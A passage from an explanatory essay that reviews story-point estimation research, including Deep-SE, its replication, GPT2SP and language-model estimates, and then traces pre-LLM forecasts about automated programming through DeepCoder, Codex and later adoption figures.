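$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}|\text{actual}_i - \text{estimated}_i|$$

An error of two points is large in DuraCloud and small in Moodle. Standardised accuracy (SA) adjusts for this by comparing the error with that of random guessing, which gives each item the story points of another item picked at random:

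$$\text{SA} = \Big(1-\frac{\text{MAE}}{\text{MAE}_{\text{random}}}\Big)\times 100$$

A perfect estimator scores 100 and random guessing scores 0. Suppose a team has given five new items 1, 2, 3, 3 and 8 points. Random guessing would be off by 3.0 points on average. The table compares a network with two constant guesses, assuming that the team's earlier items had a median of 3 and a mean of 3.4:

| Estimator | Estimates | Errors | MAE | SA |
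|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 2, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1, 0, 0, 1, 3 | 1.0 | 67 |
| Always the median | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 2, 1, 0, 0, 5 | 1.6 | 47 |
| Always the mean | 3.4 each time | 2.4, 1.4, 0.4, 0.4, 4.6 | 1.84 | 39 |

### The 2016 results

Choetkiertikul and colleagues trained a separate model for each project on the oldest 60% of its items, used the next 20% to choose settings, and tested the model on the newest 20%. A random split would have let the model learn from items written after the ones it was tested on.

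Averaged over the 16 projects, Deep-SE had an MAE of 2.09 and an SA of 52.7. The best constant guess had an MAE of about 2.8 and an SA of 36.4. Deep-SE had the lowest error in every project.

The researchers also replaced parts of the network to find out what they contributed. Word counts with a random forest, which averages many decision trees, had an average MAE of 2.82. Replacing the word counts with the LSTM's vectors lowered it to 2.61, and replacing the random forest with the highway network and regression lowered it to 2.09. Most of the apparent gain thus came from the highway network and regression, which run after the LSTM has processed the text.

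Deep-SE was much less accurate when trained on one project and tested on another. On the projects in this test, models trained on a project's own earlier items had an average MAE of 1.93, compared with 2.41 for models trained on another project from the same organisation and 3.51 for models trained on a project from a different organisation. One would expect this if every team has its own scale.

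### The replication

*Agile Effort Estimation* (Tawosi, Moussa and Sarro, 2022) reran three of the journal version's six experiments: the comparison with constant guesses, the comparison with an older text classifier, and estimation across projects. All three reruns used the published code, and the comparison with constant guesses also used the same data and split. Deep-SE's errors were slightly higher than before, which can happen because training a network involves chance. But chance can't explain why the errors of the constant guesses also differed, since the median of a fixed list of numbers is the same every time.

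They could reproduce the published figures for the constant guesses only by adding one point to every guess. In the five-item example, this means guessing 4 instead of the median of 3, which raises the MAE from 1.6 to 2.2. The mistake had made Deep-SE's competitors look much worse than they were.

The second problem was that the code capped each project's story points at their 90th percentile, a step the paper did not mention. In the Data Management project, for instance, it changed all items with 25 to 100 points to 21. Researchers can reasonably cap training data to reduce the influence of extreme values, but the code capped the test data too. If it lowered the 8 in the example to 5, the network's MAE would fall from 1.0 to 0.4 even though its estimates were no better. The corresponding author told Tawosi and colleagues that the team had not intended to change the test data.

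These are the average errors over the 16 projects:

| Version of the experiment | Deep-SE, MAE | Always the median, MAE |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 2.09 | about 2.8 |
| Rerun with the correct median, large values capped | 2.24 | about 2.3 |
| Rerun with the correct median, no cap | 2.68 | 2.61 |

Correcting the median removed nearly all of Deep-SE's advantage, and removing the cap made Deep-SE's error slightly higher than the median's. With the cap, Deep-SE had a lower error than the median in eight of the 16 projects, and the difference was statistically significant in four. The original study reported a significant advantage in 14.

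Tawosi and colleagues then tested Deep-SE on 31,960 items from 26 projects in a collection described in *A Versatile Dataset of Agile Open Source Software Projects* (2022). The median had the lower error in 11 projects and Deep-SE in ten, with five ties. Deep-SE's lead was significant in only four. Its clearest success was on Moodle, with an MAE of 3.55 against 6.31 for the median. But a team could not have known in advance whether Deep-SE would do better on its own project.

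The older text classifier, a support vector machine that uses word counts, did no better overall. In 14 of the 26 projects, its MAE equaled the median's, probably because it had learned to give every item the same value.

### More data and pretraining

Tawosi and colleagues tried to improve Deep-SE with more training data, a common remedy for a weak network. They added earlier items from the same organisation's other projects, which made the training sets 10.5 times larger on average. Deep-SE improved in five of 18 projects and got worse in 12. Evidently, more examples do not help much when they come from teams that estimate on different scales.

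Pretraining on unlabelled issues, which had taken almost 47 hours for all the trackers, also brought little benefit. Without it, Deep-SE was at least as accurate in 13 of the 26 projects and did not take significantly longer to train.

The replication confirmed that Deep-SE works worse across projects. It also found that the original test was unrealistic, because in 11 of the 16 pairs of projects, more than 97% of the training items dated from after the start of the project being estimated. When Tawosi and colleagues used only items that would have existed at the time, they had enough data to test five projects, and the median had a lower error than Deep-SE in all five.

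### GPT2SP and its correction

In 2022 Michael Fu and Chakkrit Tantithamthavorn published GPT2SP, which replaced Deep-SE's LSTM with a transformer based on GPT-2 and used subword tokens instead of whole words. They reported errors 6% to 47% lower than Deep-SE's on the same 16 projects.

In a second replication report from 2022, Tawosi and colleagues found a bug in the code that calculated GPT2SP's MAE. Fu and Tantithamthavorn accepted their correction. With the corrected code, GPT2SP had a lower error than Deep-SE in only six of the 16 projects. Its average MAE was 2.69, almost the same as Deep-SE's 2.68 and slightly above the median's 2.61. The median was best in eight projects, GPT2SP in five and Deep-SE in three.

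So a newer network design had not solved the problem, although progress had looked steady in the published figures. The comparison with the median needs no training and takes seconds to run, but it is useful only if researchers calculate it correctly.

### Why the median is hard to beat

If every item gets the same guess, the median of those items gives the lowest mean absolute error. Raising the guess from the median by one point moves it closer to the items above the median, at most half of the total, and further from the rest. When most items have one of a few small values, this error is already small.

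A model can learn to identify large items without achieving a lower MAE than always guessing the same number. Suppose 80 of 100 items have 3 points and 20 have 8. Always guessing 3 is wrong by five points on 20 items, which gives an MAE of 1.0. Suppose a network estimates 8 points for 20 items and 3 for the rest, and ten of its 20 estimates of 8 are right. This is far better than chance, since 20 items chosen at random would include only about four large ones. But the network removes five points of error for each of the ten it gets right and adds five for each of the ten it gets wrong, so its MAE is also 1.0.

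Deep-SE did better on median absolute error, the middle value when all errors are sorted by size. In the rerun without the cap, its median error was lower than that of the constant median in all 16 projects. Deep-SE was therefore often closer on a typical item but lost this advantage through larger errors on others. Part of the advantage may come from estimates between two cards. If about half of the items have 3 points and half have 5, an estimate of 4 is always off by one, while a constant guess of 3 is off by either zero or two. The mean errors are about the same, but the median error of the constant guess can be twice as large.

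### Language models on the same 16 projects

The most informative recent study, *Agile Story Point Estimation with Large Language Models* (Shetty, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2026), tested four language models on the data that Choetkiertikul and colleagues collected. It used DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi K2 and two small, cheap models, GPT-5 Nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The models received only an item's title and description and had to answer with a number.

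The researchers measured how well the estimates correlated with the team's story points. A rank correlation of 1 means the model ordered the items as the team did, and 0 means the two orders are unrelated. For comparison, the researchers used two models from *Efficient Story Point Estimation With Comparative Learning* (Khan, Xi and colleagues, 2025), both trained on 80% of each project's items. One learned from the story points, and the other from pairs of items labelled to show which needs more effort.

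| Average over 16 projects | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Trained on story points | 0.31 |
| Trained on pairs of items | 0.34 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, no examples | 0.39 |
| Kimi K2, no examples | 0.41 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, five examples from the project | 0.45 |
| Kimi K2, five examples from the project | 0.45 |

The two larger models did better without any examples than the trained models did with hundreds or thousands. Five examples helped most when they covered the project's whole range from small to large items, which indicated the team's scale. However, these items had been public for years, so the language models' training data may have included some of them along with their story points.

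Shetty and colleagues did not report the MAE or compare the models with the median. A constant guess cannot put items in any order, so the correlations do show that the text contains some information about effort. But they are too low to make the estimates much more accurate. If r is the ordinary (Pearson) correlation, the best straight-line adjustment of a model's estimates reduces the root-mean-square error to this fraction of what it would be if one always guessed the mean:

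$$\sqrt{1-r^2}$$

DeepSeek's average Pearson correlation with five examples was also 0.45, so its error would be 0.89 times that of a constant guess, only 11% lower. This explains how a model can rank items clearly better than chance and still have trouble beating the median.

Other results from 2026 are similar. Maha and colleagues had a small version of Llama 3.2 estimate each item after reading the most similar past items from the same project. It was sometimes, but not consistently, more accurate than Deep-SE and three other methods. Silva and colleagues reported an MAE of 3.77 for XLNet, a pretrained transformer, on the same collection of 23,313 items. In the replication, guessing each project's median had an MAE of about 3.0, weighted by project size. The comparison is rough because the test items may differ, but it gives no reason to think that XLNet beat the median.

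### What the text leaves out

Tawosi and colleagues suspect that similar wording is a poor guide to effort. They give examples from Spring XD, a data-processing project, of items that all concern its messaging system and share much of their vocabulary but involve different work. Preparing the system to divide its data between machines had 8 points, documenting how to set it up had 2, and fixing a setting that it ignored had 1.

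Deep-SE also processed only the first 100 tokens of each item. In the larger sample, 19% of the items contained program code or error logs, which could take up much of that space. Today's language models can process far more text.

But much of the effort depends on things that are not in the item, such as the existing code and who will do the work. Tawosi and colleagues describe a 2018 study by Ezequiel Scott and Dietmar Pfahl in which a model that used only facts about the developers, such as their workload and reputation, was more accurate than one that used the text. Adding the text to those facts made the model worse.

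The team's story points are themselves an estimate and can be wrong, like the type labels in a tracker. Choetkiertikul and colleagues cite a finding that about half of agile teams misjudge effort by 25% or more. A model that matches story points more closely would therefore not necessarily be better at forecasting how long the work takes.

An item's title and description alone thus seem to contain enough information to order the backlog roughly, but not to estimate single items reliably. Stronger language models may extract more from the same text, but they cannot recover facts missing from it.

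One way to obtain such facts is to ask the team. In *An LLM-based multi-agent framework for agile effort estimation*, Bui, Dam and Hoda (2025), of whom Dam had also worked on Deep-SE, built agents that take part in planning poker. They say companies were reluctant to use the earlier models because those models could neither explain an estimate nor discuss it. Their agents can ask about an item before voting, justify a number by pointing to similar past items and change it in response to the developers' reasons. They report lower errors than earlier methods in most comparisons, and the developers who tried the agents liked working with them. In the visitor badge example, such an agent could learn from the developer who voted 13 that the software has nowhere to store visitors.

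## What people expected of coding tools before large language models

Between 2016 and 2020, researchers, journalists, executives and programmers made many predictions about automated programming, but they meant different things by it. Some expected faster typing, where a programmer starts `print_badge(` and the editor finishes the line. Others expected a machine to write a whole program from a description, such as "print a badge for everyone on the staff". Still others expected companies to stop needing programmers. These expectations can come true separately. For example, even if machines write whole programs, companies may still need programmers to decide what the programs should do and to check that they do it.

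### Faster typing

The makers of completion tools mostly promised speed, as Kite did with its figure of 18%. Microsoft's IntelliCode team also had modest plans. Obando recalls that the tool was meant to be "useful, unobtrusive, and trustworthy", and to work without an internet connection. The team did not find a good way to measure the tool's effect, but Obando thinks this turned out not to matter. IntelliCode could make programmers feel more productive by reducing their mental effort, which is almost impossible to measure.

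In 2019, Microsoft's IntelliCode could complete a statement and infer a team's coding style. Amanda Silver, who ran the company's developer tools, wanted to go further and apply AI "to the entire application developer lifecycle" (VentureBeat, 2020).

The safest prediction was that coding tools would help programmers type faster, and it was the first to come true. Programmers accepted only one in ten of GPT-C's suggestions, but GitHub Copilot later suggested about 35% of the code in popular languages such as Java and Python, according to Microsoft.

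### What DeepCoder could do

In February 2017, many news sites announced that DeepCoder, a system from Microsoft Research and the University of Cambridge, had learned to write programs. Balog, Gaunt and colleagues (2016) had described the system three months earlier.

DeepCoder looked for a program that fitted a set of examples. It received five inputs with their outputs, all of them whole numbers or lists of whole numbers. It built programs in a small language with 34 building blocks, such as "sort" and "multiply by 4". Here is one of the paper's programs, applied to a shorter list:

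| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Input | −3, 4, −5, 2 |
| Keep the negative numbers | −3, −5 |
| Multiply by 4 | −12, −20 |
| Sort | −20, −12 |
| Reverse | −12, −20 |

The output alone reveals much of the program, because its numbers are negative, divisible by 4 and in descending order. A neural network learned to use such clues to estimate the probability that the program contained each building block. An ordinary search then tried combinations of the most probable blocks and ran each combination on the examples. If none fitted, it added the next most probable blocks and searched again.

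Good estimates save a lot of time because the number of combinations grows so fast. Balog and colleagues assume that search time is proportional to C^T, for C building blocks and T steps. With five steps, a search limited to 10 of the 34 blocks would be about 450 (3.4⁵) times faster.

In practice the gain was smaller but still large. With a limit of 861 milliseconds per program, the search could solve 60% of 500 three-step test programs if it began with the blocks that were most common overall. With the network's estimates, it could solve the same share with a limit of 27 milliseconds.

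Balog and colleagues also tried using a recurrent network to write programs token by token, as today's language models do. This was competitive with the other methods only on programs of one or two steps.

The researchers acknowledged that DeepCoder could solve only some of the simplest problems on programming competition websites. Programs in its language could not define their own loops, and the researchers tested none longer than five steps. They also suspected that their examples were more informative than those a user would supply.

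### "Stealing" code

Much of the press coverage ignored these limits. SiliconANGLE's *New AI shows even programmers are not safe from automation* (2017) did mention that DeepCoder could solve only very simple problems, but it described the system as cutting and pasting existing code and named MIT instead of Cambridge as Microsoft's partner. Boing Boing's *AI learns to write code the old-fashioned way* (2017) ended its headline with "stealing!" On the technology site Slashdot, the user jmcbain shared the news under the title *Microsoft Research Developing An AI To Put Coders Out of a Job*, in a post quoting a claim that DeepCoder "can turn your descriptions into working code in seconds".

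The AI researcher Stephen Merity, writing as Smerity, collected more than a dozen false claims about DeepCoder in *Stop saying DeepCoder steals code from StackOverflow* (2017). DeepCoder could not take code from other software or read a description. Merity thought the trouble began with harmless simplifications. One journalist wrote that the system pieced together lines of code, the next described this as copying and pasting, and others then called it theft from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions.

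Communications of the ACM's *Software Synthesis Learns By Example* correctly explained in 2017 that the researchers had generated their own training programs, but its picture caption wrongly described DeepCoder as searching a database of code snippets.

Marc Brockschmidt, one of DeepCoder's designers, told Nextgov for *Microsoft's AI is Learning to Write Code by Itself, Not Steal It* (2017) that the system was meant for people who cannot program, or would rather not, but can state their problem precisely. Merity objected that writing enough examples is exhausting, and that anyone who can do it could probably learn to program with less effort. A program can also fit every example and still fail on the next input. Large language models later removed the need to supply examples, but the programs they write can still work on every input tried and fail on the next.

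DeepCoder's line of research advanced slowly. In June 2019, the MIT News article *Toward artificial intelligence that learns to write code* described SketchAdapt, which combined a neural network with a search differently from DeepCoder. After training on three-line programs for lists of numbers, SketchAdapt could write correct four-line ones, and did so better than a copy of DeepCoder. Longer programs took too much computation. People who judged the field by program length had little reason to expect a sudden advance.

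### Forecasts about programmers

ADTmag (2016) reported in March 2016 on a survey by the research company Evans Data that asked developers what worried them most about their careers. The most common answer, chosen by 29.1%, was being replaced by AI. Another 23% chose the risk that the platform they wrote software for would become obsolete.

AI researchers expected slower change. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a survey of 352 machine-learning researchers from May and June 2016. The survey asked 36 of them when a system would be able to write concise, efficient and readable Python code for simple algorithms such as quicksort, a standard way of sorting a list. The system would get only a definition of a sorted list and some examples of quicksort at work. The median forecast was 8.2 years, or roughly August 2024. Respondents expected a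 robot to fold laundry as well as a shop employee sooner, in 5.6 years.

The occupations in the survey did not include programming. The closest was AI research, which respondents expected machines to take over in 80 to 124 years, depending on the region where they had studied. Such long-range figures vary greatly with the wording of the question. Grace and colleagues' combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people within 45 years, but this rose to 122 years when they asked when machines could take over every occupation.

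*Will humans even write code in 2040* (Billings, McCaskey and colleagues, 2017), a paper from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a US government research centre, predicted that machines would write most of their own code by 2040. Its summary says that they "will", but its introduction says only that they "might". The paper gives the example of a scientist asking how warm a cup of coffee will be in ten minutes. At the time, a colleague would work out which equation applies and write a program to solve it, but in future a machine might do both. Billings and colleagues expected people to adopt such systems quickly because nobody would have to learn a new programming language.

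Other forecasts were vague and gave no date, which makes them hard to prove wrong. In October 2017, GitHub's chief executive, Chris Wanstrath, told a conference of programmers that "the future of coding is no coding at all", as Business Insider reported in *The CEO of GitHub ... thinks automation will bring an end to traditional software programming*. He expected people to create software by speaking to a computer. *The Three Pillars of Machine Programming* (2018) predicted that computers would "participate directly in the creation of software".

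In the essay *Software 2.0*, published in November 2017 and later revised, Andrej Karpathy argued that neural networks would replace much of the code that programmers write. To recognise faces, for example, a team collects labelled pictures and trains a network instead of writing instructions, and the network's weights serve as the program. Karpathy expected most programmers to label and clean data, while a few would maintain the remaining code.

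Vicki Boykis (2017) disagreed, pointing out that people who have learned everything this work requires are practically developers already. Karpathy's students had to program the training procedure from scratch, which takes a good knowledge of Python. Boykis also thought that the best way to understand software is to read and change its source code, which is impossible with millions of weights.

Several people who built program-writing systems did not expect them to replace programmers. SketchAdapt's researchers told MIT News that the system was meant more to complement programmers than to replace them. Armando Solar-Lezama, one of the researchers, compared it to Fortran, a 1950s programming language whose designers wanted it to write programs as well as people did, but without the errors. Fortran automated much of what programmers had done until then, and programmers moved on to other work.

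### Where these views came from

Only some of these forecasts had a documented connection to coding tools. Billings and colleagues cited DeepCoder as evidence that the necessary technology already existed. They also cited Code Recommenders, a completion tool for the Eclipse editor, in suggesting that people might soon spend more time using suggestions than writing new lines. The headlines of February 2017 were about DeepCoder alone.

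The two surveys of 2016 came too early to reflect DeepCoder, which Balog and colleagues published in November. In a related question about sorting numbers, Grace and colleagues mentioned neural networks that learn to carry out simple algorithms, so they knew of research in this area, but what their respondents had in mind is unknown.

*Software 2.0* drew its examples from image recognition, speech, translation, games and databases, and none from completion tools. Karpathy's experiments with the Linux kernel's source code may have influenced the essay, but that is only a guess. Any influence of particular tools on Wanstrath is also a guess.

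Obando writes that the IntelliCode team had begun to doubt that ranking the suggestions in a completion menu would be enough. The team already considered language models promising, partly because of Gmail's Smart Compose. In the summer of 2020, OpenAI presented GPT-3, which could write simple programs although OpenAI had not trained it specifically to do so. According to Obando, this "inspired a race by several organizations", including Microsoft, to generate good code with a transformer.

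The dates do not quite support Obando's account, which makes GPT-C look like a result of this race. Microsoft's researchers published their paper on GPT-C in May 2020, shortly before OpenAI announced GPT-3, so GPT-3 cannot have inspired the original model, though it may have made the team more ambitious and persuaded Microsoft to turn the research into a product.

### From a demonstration to Copilot

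At Microsoft's Build conference that same month, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, presented a larger language model that wrote Python from English instructions. OpenAI had fine-tuned it on code from GitHub, according to WIRED. VentureBeat's columnist called the demonstration incredible but "not terribly practical", and was more interested in IntelliCode because helping programmers seemed more useful for the time being than programming for them.

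That was a reasonable view of a staged demonstration with selected examples, but it was out of date 13 months later, when GitHub released a preview of Copilot in June 2021.

Exaggerated claims continued into 2021. WIRED reports that in May of that year Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced a feature based on GPT-3 with the words "The code writes itself". The feature offered a list of formulas in a simple language similar to Excel's, from which the user had to choose the right one.

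*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) provides the best measurements of the new models. It describes Codex, a family of GPT models that OpenAI trained on 159 gigabytes of Python from GitHub. Copilot used a related version.

Codex's developers tested it on a set of 164 small problems called HumanEval. In each problem, the model gets the first line of a Python function and a description of what the function should do, and has to write the rest. For example, one function must return the sum of all odd numbers in even positions of a list. An average of 7.7 unit tests check each answer. The developers wrote the problems by hand because GitHub already contained solutions to many published ones. They used unit tests because BLEU, the measure used for DeepAPI, often gave right and wrong answers similar scores.

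Their measure, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k attempts passes all the tests. To estimate it, they generated n = 200 attempts at each problem, counted the number c that passed and averaged this expression over all problems:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the share of all possible selections of k attempts in which every attempt fails. Suppose a model makes ten attempts, two of which pass, and k is 3. There are 120 ways to choose three attempts, and 56 of them contain only failures, so pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or 53%. Calculating 1 − 0.8³ from the 20% success rate would give 49%, because that formula allows the same attempt to be chosen more than once.

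Chen and colleagues also tested the largest model that Tabnine offered for free:

| Model | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabNine | 2.6% | 4.4% | 7.6% |
| Codex, 12 million parameters | 2.0% | 3.6% | 8.6% |
| Codex, 300 million parameters | 13.2% | 20.4% | 36.3% |
| GPT-J, a general model, 6 billion parameters | 11.6% | 15.7% | 27.7% |
| Codex, 12 billion parameters | 28.8% | 46.8% | 72.3% |

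On the first attempt, the largest Codex model solved eleven times as many HumanEval problems as TabNine. HumanEval tests whether a model can write whole Python functions from a description, but TabNine was designed to continue code in many languages, so the ratio doesn't measure how much better Codex was at completing a line. The table shows how far a leading completion tool was from writing programs on request.

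Both the training data and the size of the model contributed to this advance. A 12-billion-parameter GPT model without the extra training on code solved none of the problems on the first attempt, while a Codex model a thousandth of its size solved 2%. AthenaTest also did better than GPT-3 at writing tests, which fits with GPT-3's general weakness at code. Among the Codex models, accuracy rose steadily with size. Starting from a model already trained on English made training faster but, surprisingly, did not improve the result.

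Codex resembled Deep TabNine and GPT-C in its basic design, but its largest version had about 33 times as many parameters as GPT-C. In their Codex paper, Chen and colleagues thank Jacob Jackson, TabNine's creator, among those who discussed the work or commented on drafts, but they do not specify what he contributed.

Codex still had weaknesses. Each step added to a description reduced the share of correct answers by a factor of two to three. When asked to subtract 4 from two variables, it subtracted it from only one. On a separate set of contest problems, its first answer was right for 4% of the introductory problems and 0.02% of the hardest.

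Codex's accuracy on the introductory problems rose to 23% when the researchers generated 1,000 programs for each problem and kept only those that worked on the three examples it included. DeepCoder had also tried many programs and checked them against examples, but Codex also used the problem's description and wrote in an ordinary programming language.

A year later, DeepMind's AlphaCode outperformed Codex on contest problems. Solar-Lezama had predicted in 2017 that program synthesis could greatly reduce the work of developing software. He called AlphaCode's results "very impressive" in an article that Portside republished.

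### How the forecasts fared by 2026

| Forecast | Expected date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Python code for simple algorithms (Grace and colleagues) | about 2024 | Codex wrote simple functions in 2021 |
| Machines write most code (Billings and colleagues) | 2040 | True at Anthropic by 2026 |
| Networks replace much written code (*Software 2.0*) | none | True in some fields, but networks also write a great deal of ordinary code |
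| "No coding at all" (Wanstrath) | none | Many people describe what they want, and a model writes the code |

The researchers' forecast for Python was about three years too late if Codex counts. It may not count, because the survey strictly required the system to work from a definition and a few examples, and Codex had almost certainly processed many copies of quicksort during training.

Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude had written over 90% of the company's code contributions in September (Infobae, *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September*, October 2026). The filing came 14 years before the date in the Oak Ridge forecast. One AI company does not represent the whole software industry, though, and Anthropic has unusually good access to its own models.

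A 90% share also does not mean that programmers' work has shrunk by 90%. Anthropic's engineers each contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. If they wrote 5% of it themselves, that would be more than twice their total daily output in 2024. According to the filing, engineers increasingly direct and review the work instead of writing code line by line.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, as MIT Sloan reports in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026). At the upper end, each release therefore involved about twice as much coding activity as before. Downloads did not keep pace either. Chen and colleagues had warned of something similar in 2021, because writing code is only part of an engineer's job.

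Neither result measures how many programmers companies employ, so they cannot settle whether AI is replacing programmers, but they do show that the work has changed. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) argues that people are spending less effort writing programs and more specifying and evaluating them, because many decisions depend on information that only a particular person or organisation has.

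Even checking code may not remain a human job. *AI Can Do Your Homework. Now What?* (2026), a report on a workshop about computing education, describes a teacher who designed a course on reading code because students would write less of it. Six months later, having just spent a week getting one model to write code and another to review it without anyone reading the result, the teacher no longer believed that students would need to read code.

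Another participant defended code, arguing that people write programs because English is ambiguous. A model can write the program for "add badges for visitors" in minutes, but someone still has to decide whether a weekly visitor needs a new badge each time.
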